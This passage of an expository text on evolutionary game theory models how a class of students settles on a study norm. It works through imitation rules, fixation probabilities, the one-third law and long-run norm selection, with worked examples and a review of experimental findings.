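| Logit, β = 1 | 59.7 | 40.7 | 19.0 |

Proportional imitation and the Fermi rule give the same net gain, but under the Fermi rule nearly 49 students switch. The result therefore varies randomly by about seven students, and because the cohort is only four students above its tipping share, it could easily fall below it. Under proportional imitation with known average payoffs, no R student ever switches away from R, so the cohort cannot fall back. Most of the large gain under the logit rule comes from students choosing almost at random, which pulls any class towards an even split, rather than from R's advantage.

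### When the rule reverses the result

When payoffs only weakly influence copying, the exact formula seldom matters. Huang, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics*, studied general copying functions, requiring only that the first effect of a small β be linear in the payoff difference. Any two such functions give the same chances of takeover and the same waiting times once β is rescaled, because a steeper function acts like a larger β.

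The exception concerns the sign of a constant, k₀, which multiplies the payoff difference. People tend to copy those who do better when k₀ is positive and those who do worse when it is negative. A negative k₀ therefore reverses the standard results. Under the standard one-third law, a behaviour started by one person in a large population has a better chance of taking over than the neutral benchmark if its tipping share is below one third. With a negative k₀, the tipping share must be above one third. In the classroom game, R would then beat the benchmark at rewards between 0 and 2 and fall short of it between 2 and 3. R would also be the more successful of the two invaders when r is below 1.5, rather than above it.

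Students may mistake a less successful behaviour for a better one, and copy it, if they see only part of the payoff. For example, they can easily notice a classmate's free weekend, but not how little that classmate learned.

### How people update in a repeated game

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, tried to measure these rules directly. They recruited 400 first-semester biology students at three German universities and divided them into 25 groups of 16. Each student played 25 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma for real money with four neighbours on a virtual grid. In this game, defecting always earns a player more, but both players earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Students in fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, and those in the other ten got new ones every round. After each round, players saw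 what their neighbours had chosen and earned.

In the groups with fixed neighbours, 62 per cent of decisions at the start were consistent with copying the most successful person in view, including the player themselves. The unexplained share shrank by about 4 per cent per round, to about 15 per cent in the last round. The Fermi rule, applied to the best-earning neighbour who had made the other choice, fitted with β = 1.20 ± 0.25. With payoffs in euros, a player would copy a neighbour who had earned one euro more about 77 per cent of the time. Defectors were more reluctant to switch than cooperators. Traulsen and colleagues conclude that payoffs influenced copying too strongly for approximations based on a small β to be reliable.

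Players also switched often when they had nobody to copy. When all four neighbours had made the same choice as the player, cooperators switched 28 per cent of the time and defectors 25 per cent. Most models assume far less spontaneous switching. If a quarter of students switched spontaneously at each revision in the classroom game, proportional imitation would be too weak to sustain two norms, whatever the reward, and the class would settle at a single mixture.

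That number may not apply to a classroom. A cooperator among cooperators may defect deliberately, to exploit them before someone else does. Switching may also have been worthwhile in this particular game, and people might experiment less where it brings no benefit. In simulations described in *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), random changes raised average payoffs over the experiment's 25 rounds.

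The evidence for copying is weaker than the 62 per cent suggests. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the same data and noticed that defection was almost always the most successful choice that players could see, so anyone who defected for any reason looked like an imitator. When they randomly shuffled the neighbourhoods 10,000 times, apparent imitation was only slightly less common than in the real data, although the difference was statistically significant.

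They also found that players who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours had cooperated, while players who had just defected were less likely to cooperate in that situation. None of the rules above predicts this. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* proposes that people repeat choices that have met their own aspirations, without comparing themselves with others. In simulations of networked Prisoner's Dilemmas, *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) found that reinforcement learning was the only rule tested that reproduced all the experimental results.

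### Errors in coordination games

Experiments on coordination games resemble the classroom more closely, and they show much less noise. In *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, Mäs and Nax (2016) had people coordinate with their neighbours in a network. Ninety-six per cent of decisions were best replies to what others had just done. Deviations were less frequent when they meant a larger loss of payoff, and some people deviated more than others.

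In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, Lim and Neary (2016) ran 12 sessions of 200 periods at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, with 20 students in each session. Everyone earned more by matching more of the others, but each session had two camps that preferred different conventions. More than 92 per cent of choices were best replies to the others' choices in the previous period. Players saw how many people had made each choice but not what any other player had earned, so they could not have copied successful players. The high rate of best replies is therefore not evidence that people prefer calculating to copying.

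The deviations did not look random. In the first of three versions of the game, when one camp's favourite convention was the best reply, its own members deviated 2 per cent of the time and members of the other camp 21 per cent. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) notes that Mäs and Nax also saw fewer deviations when the best reply was the option a person preferred. In Hong Kong, players who had just deviated deviated again about half the time, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for those who had just played a best reply. Some said afterwards that they had wanted to show they were unhappy with the prevailing convention. Deviations became rarer over the session. Mäs and Nax, by contrast, found little sign that deviations clustered in time.

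The two studies appear to disagree on whether the error rate depends on how much payoff an error loses. Lim and Neary report that deviations were rarer when the best reply paid more, but that the payoff from deviating made no difference. The logit rule requires both payoffs to matter, and they found no session in which both did. But the two effects are hard to separate in their game. For a player in the first camp, the best reply paid 0.30 and the deviation 0.20 when 10 of the 19 others chose that camp's favourite, and 0.54 and 0.02 when 18 did. So when the best reply paid more, an error also lost more. The effect of the best reply's payoff was also clear in only one of the three versions of the game.

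Together with Mäs and Nax's direct finding, this makes it likely that people err less when an error would lower their payoff more, though perhaps not as the logit formula describes. A model that assumes errors are independent across decisions would also leave out students who keep resisting a convention they dislike.

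## The chance that one student changes the whole cohort

Suppose a whole class takes shortcuts until one student starts doing the assignment properly. At r = 1.8, the replicator equation predicts that this student's strategy, R, will die out, because R needs 40 per cent of the class before it spreads. In a finite class, however, enough students may imitate R by chance to push it past that threshold, and it can then spread to everyone. The *fixation probability*, ρ, is the chance that R spreads from one student to the whole class.

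### Deriving the fixation probability

Let k be the number of R students in a class of N. If students reconsider one at a time, each step raises k by one with probability T⁺ₖ, lowers it by one with probability T⁻ₖ, or leaves it unchanged. Once k reaches 0 or N, it stays there, because imitation cannot bring back a lost behaviour. Every class that only imitates therefore eventually ends with a single norm.

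Write φₖ for the chance that a class with k R students ends up all-R. Then φ₀ = 0, φ_N = 1, and ρ is φ₁. Traulsen and Hauert find ρ in four steps:

1. **Look one step ahead.** The chance of success now is the average of the chances after the next step: φₖ = T⁺ₖφₖ₊₁ + T⁻ₖφₖ₋₁ + (1 − T⁺ₖ − T⁻ₖ)φₖ.
2. **Rearrange.** This gives φₖ₊₁ − φₖ = γₖ(φₖ − φₖ₋₁), where γₖ = T⁻ₖ/T⁺ₖ. Student number k + 1 adds γₖ times as much to the chance of success as student number k did.
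3. **Multiply.** The first R student adds ρ, the second adds γ₁ρ, the third adds γ₁γ₂ρ, and so on.
4. **Add up.** Together the N additions raise the chance from 0 to 1, so ρ(1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ_{N−1}) = 1.

Hence

ρ = 1/(1 + Σᵢ₌₁^{N−1} Πⱼ₌₁^{i} T⁻ⱼ/T⁺ⱼ)

and, for k starters, φₖ is ρ times the first k terms of the same sum:

φₖ = ρ(1 + Σᵢ₌₁^{k−1} Πⱼ₌₁^{i} T⁻ⱼ/T⁺ⱼ)

Only the ratio of the two chances enters, so ρ does not depend on how often students reconsider.

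When payoffs make no difference, moves up and down are equally likely and every γ equals 1. All N additions are then the same size, so ρ = 1/N and φₖ = k/N. Symmetry gives the same answer, because if students copy at random for long enough, everyone's behaviour traces back to one member of the original class, and each of the N members is equally likely to be that one. A newcomer does better than chance if ρ is above the neutral benchmark of 1/N.

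Under the Fermi rule, γₖ = exp(−βDₖ), where Dₖ is R's payoff minus O's when k students play R. Since students do not meet themselves, the classroom payoffs give

Dₖ = r − 3 + (3k − 1)/(N − 1)

The formula for ρ also covers other rules that change one student at a time, but the value of ρ can be very different under them. Under proportional imitation with known average payoffs, nobody copies a student who is doing worse, so a lone R student who earns less than the others has no chance of changing the whole cohort.

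### A class of four

A class of four is small enough to work out by hand. Take r = 1.5 and β = 1:

| R students | R earns | O earns | γ | Chance of all-R | Chance if payoffs made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 2.30 | 17% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 56% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0 | 0.31 | 90% | 75% |

The sum is 1 + 2.30 + (2.30 × 0.85) + (2.30 × 0.85 × 0.31), or about 5.86, so ρ is 1/5.86, or about 0.17. If two students start with R, the probability that the whole cohort adopts it is (1 + 2.30)/5.86, or about 0.56. A lone R student has a lower payoff than the other three and is more than twice as likely to give up R as to win someone over. Once a second student joins, R has the higher payoff and is more likely to gain a student than to lose one.

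### A class of a hundred

With β = 0.1, imitation is quite weak, since a student copies a classmate who earns one unit more only 52.5 per cent of the time. For N = 100, the neutral benchmark is 0.01.

| Reward r | Tipping share | ρ for one R student | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.000032 | 1 in 31,000 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 0.00055 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.0044 | 1 in 225 |
| 2.5 | 17% | 0.018 | 1 in 56 |
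| 3 | 0% | 0.043 | 1 in 23 |

A weak bias has such a large effect because the ratios multiply. At r = 1, a move down is never more than 1.22 times as likely as a move up, but the odds are against R at each of the first 66 values of k. Even at r = 3, where R has the higher payoff from the start, the lone student usually fails to change the cohort. With β this low, a few unlucky imitations are enough to eliminate a behaviour that only one or two students show.

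To see what the peer effects contribute, suppose students didn't mind being out of step. R's advantage would then be r − 2 whatever the others did. When the gap D is constant, the sum simplifies to

ρ = (1 − e^{−βD})/(1 − e^{−βDN})

At r = 2.5, a lone R student has a 4.9 per cent chance of changing the whole cohort without peer effects, against 1.8 per cent in the classroom game, so peer pressure protects the shortcut norm. At r = 1.5 the effect is reversed, with a chance of 0.035 per cent without peer effects and 0.055 per cent in the classroom game. Peer pressure in the classroom game hinders R at first but favours it once more than half the class has adopted it.

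### Starting with more than one student

A teacher might persuade several students to change together. At r = 1.8 in a class of 100, the chance that R takes over is:

| R students at the start | β = 0 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | almost 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 4% | almost 0 |
| 20 | 20% | 20% | 12% | 0.03% |
| 30 | 30% | 31% | 28% | 4% |
| 40 | 40% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
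| 50 | 50% | 54% | 71% | 96% |
| 60 | 60% | 65% | 86% | over 99.9% |

When β = 0, the chance of success rises in a straight line with the number of starters. As β increases, the line bends into an S that is flat at both ends and steepest near the tipping share. When β is very large, the curve becomes a step. Altrock and Traulsen (2009), in *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*, show that the chance in this limit is 0 below the tipping number, 1 above it, and one half if the class starts exactly on it.

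The width of the S depends on both β and N. According to *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (Chalub and Souza, 2025), the curve for a large population in a coordination game is close to a cumulative normal distribution centred on x*. In the classroom game, its standard deviation as a share of the class is about 1/√(3βN). For a class of 100, that is 18 percentage points at β = 0.1 and 6 points at β = 1. The outcome near x* is therefore uncertain even when β is fairly high. Under the replicator equation, the two courses of 200 students at r = 1.8 discussed earlier reach opposite norms. With β = 1, however, the course that starts with 84 R students ends up all-R with probability 69 per cent, and the one that starts with 76 does so with probability 31 per cent.

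Below the tipping share, each extra starter raises the chance of success by more than the one before, so students are more likely to succeed if they start together. At r = 1.8 and β = 0.1, ten students who start at the same time have a 3.6 per cent chance of succeeding. If the same ten tried one after another, each starting only after the previous attempt had died out, the chance that any of them succeeded would be 2.1 per cent. The relative advantage of starting together is much larger when imitation is stronger. At β = 1, a lone starter has a chance of about 1 in 250 billion, and ten together have about 1 in 10 million. Both chances are negligible in practice, so the teacher would need to recruit something like 35 or 40 students.

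Traulsen and colleagues replaced the sums in φₖ with integrals, which gives a short formula that works for any β and any number of starters. The formula matched simulations of a population of only 20, with 10,000 runs for each starting number.

The S shape is specific to coordination games. In a coexistence game, such as students copying classmates' drafts, the population first moves to the stable mixture, so its starting point has almost no effect on which behaviour eventually takes over. Traulsen and colleagues give an example with 20 people in which the chance of full cooperation is about 15 per cent for any starting share of cooperators between a quarter and three quarters.

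### The one-third law

Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, asked how cooperation could begin among people who always defect. They considered a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a newcomer who plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. Always defecting and tit-for-tat are each the best reply to themselves if the game lasts long enough, so the newcomer faces a tipping share, as a lone R student does. They found a simple condition for the newcomer to do better than chance. If payoffs have only a weak influence and the population is large, ρ is above 1/N when

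x* < 1/3

In the general payoff matrix, the condition is a + 2b > c + 2d. With the payoffs Nowak and colleagues used, tit-for-tat meets it when pairs play more than three rounds on average. In the classroom game, x* is 1 − r/3, so a lone R student is more likely to change the whole cohort than under neutral drift when r is above 2.

The condition follows from the formula for ρ. When βN is small, each product of ratios is close to 1 minus β times the sum of the payoff gaps in it. The gap D₁ appears in all N − 1 products, D₂ in N − 2 of them, and D_{N−1} in only one. This gives

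1/ρ ≈ N − β Σₖ (N − k)Dₖ

The newcomer therefore does better than chance if the average payoff gap, weighted by N − k, is positive. Under these weights the average share of R students is about one third. The gap changes by the same amount with every additional R student, so its weighted average equals the gap when a third of the class plays R, which is 3 × 1/3 + r − 3 = r − 2.

The exact threshold for a class of N students is slightly below 2, at r = 2 − 1/(N − 1), because students do not meet themselves. It is about 1.99 in a class of 100 and 1.95 in a class of 20.

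*The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics* (Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak, 2007) shows that the weights reflect how much time an attempt spends, on average, at each value of k. When payoffs barely matter, half of all attempts end at the first switch, and few get far. Counting only the steps at which somebody switches, an attempt that starts with one R student spends on average 2(N − k)/N steps at each value of k. In a class of 100, that is about two steps at k = 1, one at k = 50 and almost none at k = 99. Averaged over these steps, one third of the people a student meets play R and two thirds play O. A lone innovator's prospects therefore depend mostly on how R performs while it is rare, though encounters after the first few also matter.

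R becomes payoff-dominant at r = 2, which is also the threshold above which a lone R student beats chance, but this is a coincidence. In the classroom game, an O student loses twice as much from a mismatch as an R student does. When a third of the class plays R, an R student is mismatched in two thirds of meetings and an O student in one third, so both lose the same amount on average and their average payoffs differ by r − 2. If each lost 1.5 per mismatch, R would still become payoff-dominant at r = 2, but a lone R student would need r above 2.5 to beat chance.

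The condition is easier to meet for a group of starters than for a single student. Traulsen and Hauert's approximation for weak imitation implies that a group with starting share x₀ has a better chance of changing the whole cohort than the benchmark, k/N, if x* is below (1 + x₀)/3. In the classroom game, that means r must be above 2 − x₀. With x₀ = 0.3, the threshold is 1.7, and r was 1.8, which is why 30 starters did slightly better at β = 0.01 than at β = 0 in the earlier table.

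### When neither norm is easily invaded

The law applies to O as well. One student who starts taking shortcuts in an all-R class beats chance if O's tipping share is below one third, which means that R's is above two thirds and r is below 1. With weak imitation in a large class there are three ranges:

| Reward r | Tipping share for R | One R student in an all-O class | One O student in an all-R class |
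|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | above 2/3 | worse than chance | better than chance |
| 1 to 2 | 1/3 to 2/3 | worse than chance | worse than chance |
| 2 to 3 | below 1/3 | better than chance | worse than chance |

Between r = 1 and r = 2, a class's existing norm is hard to displace. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, describe this as selection opposing change. At r = 1.5, with N = 100 and β = 0.1, a lone R student converts the whole class with probability 0.00055 and a lone O student with probability 0.00053, both about a twentieth of the neutral benchmark. Risk dominance switches from one norm to the other at r = 1.5, but neither norm becomes easy to invade. Risk dominance determines which of the two probabilities is larger, and so which norm prevails in the long run if students keep experimenting.

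Nowak and colleagues used the benchmark to redefine evolutionary stability for finite populations. They call a norm stable if a lone newcomer earns less than the others and has a lower than neutral chance of taking over. In the classroom game with weak imitation, both norms are stable when r is between 1 and 2, but only R is stable when r is between 2 and 3.

In that upper range, a lone R student earns less than everyone else but still has a better-than-neutral chance of converting the class. The disadvantage lasts only until R reaches its tipping share, and the later advantage is large enough to make up for it. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* shows that such cases exist for every finite population size. A teacher who saw the first few R students lose out might conclude too early that R cannot spread.

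### When copying is not weak

The one-third law requires βN to be small, and a class can fail this condition even when β itself looks small. With β = 0.1 and N = 100, βN is 10. In that class a lone R student at r = 2 has a chance of 0.0044, less than half the neutral benchmark. The reward has to reach about 2.27 before ρ is above 0.01. For a class of 100, the threshold rises with β as follows:

| β | r needed to beat chance | Tipping share at that r |
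|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.99 | 34% |
| 0.01 | 2.02 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 24% |
| 1 | 2.65 | 12% |
| 10 | 2.86 | 5% |

Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory*, explain the problem by the order in which two limits are taken. If β shrinks towards zero first and N grows afterwards, the threshold is r = 2. If N grows first, a lone newcomer does better than chance only when its initial payoff is at least as high as the others'. In the classroom game, this puts the threshold at r = 3, where the O norm becomes unstable under the replicator equation. Both thresholds are correct, but they apply to different classes. The order matters only because payoffs depend on what others do. With a constant payoff gap, the newcomer does better than chance whenever the gap is positive, for any β and N.

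According to Ohtsuki and colleagues, a newcomer in a large population whose tipping share is above one third does worse than chance no matter how large βN is, as long as β itself is small. As selection gets stronger and βN grows, the tipping share must be even lower for the newcomer to do better than chance. Taylor and colleagues give an example with a tipping share of two ninths, in which the newcomer does better than chance in populations of 10 to 76 but worse in populations of 77 or more.

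Students may copy too selectively for the law to apply to them. In the experiment with 400 biology students, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues estimated β at 1.20 per euro. If one unit of payoff in the classroom game mattered about as much as a euro, βN would be 120 in a class of 100, and a lone R student would need a reward above 2.65. But payoffs are harder to see in a real course, which would lower β.

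The law also gives little indication of how large the advantage is. With weak imitation in a large class, ρ is approximately 1/N + β(r − 2)/2. For N = 100, β = 0.001 and r = 2.5, this is 1.025 per cent, compared with 1 per cent by chance alone, so a lone innovator with this advantage still fails about 99 times out of 100.

Real classes gain and lose students during a term, but all these formulas assume a fixed N. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* suggests that a similar rule may not hold when the population size fluctuates.

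### The mean-potential law

Nałęcz-Jawecki and Miękisz (2018), in *Mean-potential law in evolutionary games*, derive the one-third law from a more general result. They represent the population as a point that slides downhill on a landscape while random shocks push it in both directions. The point's horizontal position is the share x of the population that plays the new behaviour. The ground slopes down towards larger x where that behaviour has the higher payoff, and up where it has the lower one. In a coordination game, the landscape is a single hill with its top at x*.

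Their *mean-potential law* says that, with weak selection in a large population, a lone newcomer does better than chance if the landscape at x = 0 is higher than its average height. In the classroom game the height is proportional to

h(x) = (3 − r)x − 1.5x²

which is 0 at x = 0 and averages (2 − r)/2 over all values of x. The starting point is above the average when r is greater than 2, as the one-third law requires.

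Because the law uses the whole landscape, it also covers copying rules for which the one-third threshold is wrong. Suppose students are slightly more likely to copy a classmate who earns more than one who earns less, regardless of how much more. The hill then has straight sides, and the newcomer beats chance only if x* is below 1 − √½, or about 29 per cent. For a lone R student to beat chance, the reward would have to be above 2.12.

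The condition also changes when students work in larger groups, because the payoff gap may no longer rise evenly with x. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* extends the one-third law to groups of any size. For groups of three, one compares the weighted sums of the payoffs to R and O, with weights of 3, 2 and 1 for zero, one and two R partners. All of these payoffs affect the result, so the tipping share alone no longer determines whether a lone student does better than chance.

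## Which norm prevails when experimentation never stops

A class whose students only copy one another eventually settles on one norm and keeps it forever. Real students also try things that nobody around them is doing, perhaps after reading a guide to writing good reflections or finding a new shortcut. Because of these experiments, no norm is permanent, but the class may still spend much more time under one than under the other. The *stationary distribution* gives the long-run share of time the class spends in each state, and it doesn't depend on how the class began.

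Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, add experimentation to the Fermi rule. At each step one randomly chosen student reconsiders. With probability μ, the experimentation rate, the student switches to the other behaviour regardless of what classmates do or earn. Otherwise the student compares payoffs with a classmate and copies as before.

### From a hundred students to two norms

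An all-O class stays as it is until somebody experiments. After that, copying usually brings the class back to all-O but occasionally carries it to all-R. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) explains why the class is uniform nearly all the time when μ is small enough. As experiments become rarer, the wait for the next one grows without limit, while the time copying needs to make the class uniform again stays bounded.

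Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, simplify the calculation by ignoring the mixed states and treating the population as jumping from one norm to another. This gives a *Markov chain*, a process in which the chances of the next move depend only on the current state, with one state for each norm. For a class of 100 with two behaviours, this reduces the number of states from 101 to two.

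A jump from O to R requires an O student to try R, which has probability μ, and R then to spread from that student to everyone, which has probability ρ_R. The chance of a jump is therefore μρ_R in one direction and μρ_O in the other. In the long run there are as many jumps each way, so the time under O multiplied by μρ_R must equal the time under R multiplied by μρ_O. The μ cancels, and

share of time under R = ρ_R/(ρ_R + ρ_O)

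At r = 1.8, with N = 100 and β = 0.1, it takes roughly 500 experiments on average before one turns an all-O class into an all-R class, and roughly 10,000 before one does the reverse, so the class spends about 95 per cent of its time under R.

The method works for any number of norms, because a third behaviour rarely appears while two others are still competing. Fudenberg and Imhof give an example with three norms that pay each person 1, 2.5 and 4 when everybody follows them. In a population of 10, the norm that pays 1 prevails 72 per cent of the time. Its followers earn 1 or 2 when they meet someone who follows another norm, while the other person earns only 0.1, and such meetings matter a lot in a small group. In a population of 50, the norm that pays 4 prevails 92 per cent of the time.

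McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"*, proves the same result differently and extends it to some processes in which the population cannot reach every state from every other. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) covers several populations that affect one another, as students and teachers might. Each population has its own norm, and a single jump changes only one norm.

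### How rare experiments have to be

Wu and colleagues worked out when the two-norm shortcut is accurate. They measure its error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the time shares in the true stationary distribution and those in the simplified one, so 0 means the two agree and 1 means they don't overlap. For every two-strategy game except coexistence games, the error stays small if μ is well below 1/(N ln N), which is about 0.002 for a class of 100.

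The safe limit for μ is that number multiplied by the error one is willing to accept. For an error of 5 per cent, μ should be about 0.0001. In the classroom game at r = 1.5 and β = 0.1, a class of 100 with that rate is mixed less than 5 per cent of the time. With μ = 0.001, it is mixed more than a third of the time, although in more than half of those mixed periods only one, two or three students differ from the rest.

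At a rate of 0.0001, a class of 100 students who each reconsidered once a week would produce about one experiment every two years. Students in the studies described earlier departed from the expected choice far more often, between 4 and 8 per cent of the time in the coordination games and about a quarter of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

At a realistic rate of experimentation, the outcome depends on β. Suppose 5 per cent of decisions are experiments and r = 1.5. With β = 0.1, copying is too weak to sustain either norm, and the class stays close to an even split. With β = 1.2, either norm can persist, with 7 or 8 per cent of the class deviating from it at any time. In the second case, the reduced chain still describes the class's behaviour fairly well, but it does not give the exact share of time spent under each norm.

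More experimentation does not change the reward at which the balance tips from O to R. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2009) treat the general question in *Strategy Abundance in 2×2 Games for Arbitrary Mutation Rates*. In the classroom game, the result follows from symmetry. At the tipping reward, which is 1.495 in a class of 100, R's advantage when k students play R equals O's advantage when k students play O. If students experiment equally often in both directions, the class then spends equal time on each side of an even split, whatever μ is.

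In a coexistence game, such as one where students can copy classmates' drafts, a mixed class is stable and stays mixed until an extremely unlikely run of luck makes it uniform. According to Wu and colleagues, reducing the analysis to uniform states works for these games only if the rate of experimentation is below about e^(−N)/√N. For a class of 100, this is less than one in 10⁴⁴, so the reduction is useless here.

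### The odds of R over O

The share of time under R depends only on the ratio of the two fixation probabilities, which is much simpler than either of them. Traulsen and Hauert obtain it from the sum that gave ρ. In that sum, the first R student contributes ρ_R, and the last contributes ρ_R multiplied by all the ratios γ₁γ₂⋯γ_{N−1}. But the last contribution is also the difference between certain success and the chance of success when a single O student remains. That difference is the chance that the single O student wins everyone over, which is ρ_O. Therefore

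ρ_O = ρ_R γ₁γ₂⋯γ_{N−1}

Under the Fermi rule γₖ = exp(−βDₖ), so multiplying the ratios means adding the payoff differences:

ρ_R/ρ_O = exp(β Σₖ Dₖ)

where k runs from 1 to N − 1. Every value of k has the same weight in this sum, whereas the one-third law gives more weight to the early stages of an invasion. The ratio ρ_R/ρ_O compares complete journeys in the two directions, and each journey passes through every state. With equal weights, the average payoff gap is close to the gap in an evenly split class, which is why risk dominance matters here.

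In the classroom game Dₖ = r − 3 + (3k − 1)/(N − 1). Adding up the 99 terms for a class of 100 gives

ρ_R/ρ_O = exp(β(99r − 148))

The exponent is zero at r = 148/99, or about 1.495. R prevails more than half the time when the reward is above that value, and O does when it is below. In a class of N students, the switch occurs at r = 1.5 − 1/(2(N − 1)), which gives 1.47 for a class of 20. The switch point is slightly below the risk-dominance value of 1.5 because students do not meet themselves.

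The earlier example of a class of four provides a check. Its three payoff differences at r = 1.5 add up to 0.5, so with β = 1 the odds should be e^0.5, or 1.65. The three ratios in the table, 2.30, 0.85 and 0.31, multiply to 0.606, and 1/0.606 is also about 1.65.

### A steep curve instead of a cliff

Turning the odds into a share of time gives

share of time under R = 1/(1 + exp(−β(99r − 148)))

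This is the S-shaped curve of the Fermi rule again, but about a hundred times steeper. For a class of 100, the percentage of time under R is:

| Reward r | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 38% | 0.7% | almost 0 |
| 1.2 | 43% | 5% | almost 0 |
| 1.4 | 48% | 28% | 0.9% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 51% | 56% |
| 1.6 | 53% | 74% | 99.4% |
| 1.8 | 58% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 2.0 | 62% | 99.3% | almost 100% |

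R's share of time rises from 10 to 90 per cent over a range of rewards 2 ln 9/(99β) wide, which is one measure of the steepness. This width is about 0.44 at β = 0.1 and 0.09 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.01 it is 4.4, wider than the range of rewards in which both norms are equilibria. Even at r = 3, where O stops being an equilibrium, a class that copies this weakly would spend 18 per cent of its time under O.

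The width is therefore proportional to 1/(βN), so for a given β, a reward just above 1.5 has a larger effect in a large class than in a small one. With β = 0.1, the 10-to-90 range is about 0.2 in a course of 200 and 2.3 in a seminar of 20. Raising r from 1.4 to 1.6 in the seminar would hardly change how often each norm prevails.

Published models can produce an even sharper switch if they add up each student's payoffs instead of averaging them. In a class of 100, this multiplies every payoff difference by 99. At β = 0.1, the range then shrinks from 0.44 to less than 0.005, and the curve looks like a vertical step.

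The peer effects determine where the switch lies but not how wide it is. Without them, the odds would be exp(99β(r − 2)), and the curve would have the same shape but be centred on r = 2. The mismatch penalties move the centre down to about 1.5 because O students lose twice as much from a mismatch as R students do. This kind of selection probably explains the threshold at r ≈ 1.5 that Ogbo and colleagues report.

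Under the replicator equation, the thresholds are instead 0 and 3, because a class never leaves a norm that is still an equilibrium. With endless experimentation, a class eventually leaves every norm, so the time it spends at each one matters. Which description suits a particular class depends on how long a change of norm takes compared with a term or a degree.

The curve assumes that students experiment equally often under both norms. If the rates differ, the odds must be multiplied by their ratio. If students in an all-O class try R twice as often as students in an all-R class try O, the switch moves from 1.495 to about 1.42 at β = 0.1, and to about 0.8 at β = 0.01. Encouraging students to try good practice can therefore have the same long-run effect as raising the reward, and its effect is largest where students respond weakly to payoffs.

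In Fudenberg and Imhof's example with three norms, the middle norm's share of time rose from 6 to 87 per cent in a population of 10 when its followers experimented a hundredth as often. In a population of 50, the same change left its share below 1 per cent. Population size matters because differences in payoff accumulate with every additional person, while a difference in experimentation rates counts only once.

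### Counting simultaneous mistakes

Economists had reached the risk-dominance prediction in a different way more than a decade earlier. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which more successful strategies expand and mutations disturb the process in every period. In the usual version, each person chooses the best reply to what the others did in the previous period, but makes a mistake with a small probability ε.

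In a class of 100 at r = 2, the tipping share for R is one third. If a few students in an all-O class play R by mistake, O remains the best reply and they return to it in the next period. R becomes the best reply for everybody else only if roughly 33 students make the mistake at the same time, which has a probability of order ε³³. To leave an all-R class, roughly 67 students have to switch to O at once, which has a probability of order ε⁶⁷. There are as many ways to choose 33 students out of 100 as there are to choose 67, so the difference comes almost entirely from the exponents. With ε = 0.1, the class is about 10³⁴ times more likely to leave O in a given period than to leave R.

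As ε approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit and the share of time under R approaches 1. A norm is *stochastically stable* if its share of time does not vanish in this limit. In a large population, the stochastically stable norm is the risk-dominant one, because more people have to abandon it before it fails.

Mailath and colleagues mention that the norm with the higher payoff always wins in the special case where both behaviours have the same worst possible payoff. In the classroom game this happens at r = 1, where R and O each get 0 against the other. At that value, the payoff is higher when everyone follows O than when everyone follows R, and O is also risk-dominant.

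*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) shows that conventions can form even when people know very little. Players see only a sample of what others have done, choose the best reply to it, and occasionally make mistakes. Society settles into one convention and now and then switches to another. In games with two strategies, the stochastically stable convention is essentially the risk-dominant one, but the paper notes that the two can differ in more general games.

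Mistake counting and the imitation model place the switch between norms at the same point, but the switch is more gradual in the imitation model. At r = 1.6, it takes about 47 mistakes to leave O and 53 to leave R, and this small difference is enough that the share of time spent at R approaches 100 per cent as mistakes become rarer. In the imitation model with β = 0.1, R prevails 74 per cent of the time at r = 1.6, and making experiments rarer does not raise that share. One experiment is enough to start a change in either direction, so μ affects both norms equally. Only a larger class or stronger imitation makes the switch sharper in this model.

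### Mistakes that depend on the norm

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, objected that the prediction rests on an assumption about mistakes that nobody had justified. If a mistake is really an experiment, people should experiment less when they are doing well. In their example, one norm has a payoff of 8 and the other 6, but the norm with the lower payoff is risk-dominant and has a tipping share of 40 per cent. The classroom game at r = 1.8 has the same structure, with O as the norm with the higher payoff and R as the risk-dominant one.

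With equal mistake rates, R wins because overturning O takes only 40 per cent of the class, whereas overturning R takes 60 per cent. Suppose instead that the mistake rate is ε when R is above its tipping share and ε^α when it is below. In a class of N students, all-O then switches to R with a probability of order ε^(0.4αN), and all-R switches to O with a probability of order ε^(0.6N), so O wins if α is above 1.5. For instance, if students in an R class make a mistake once in 100 decisions, O wins only if students in an O class make one less than once in 1,000.

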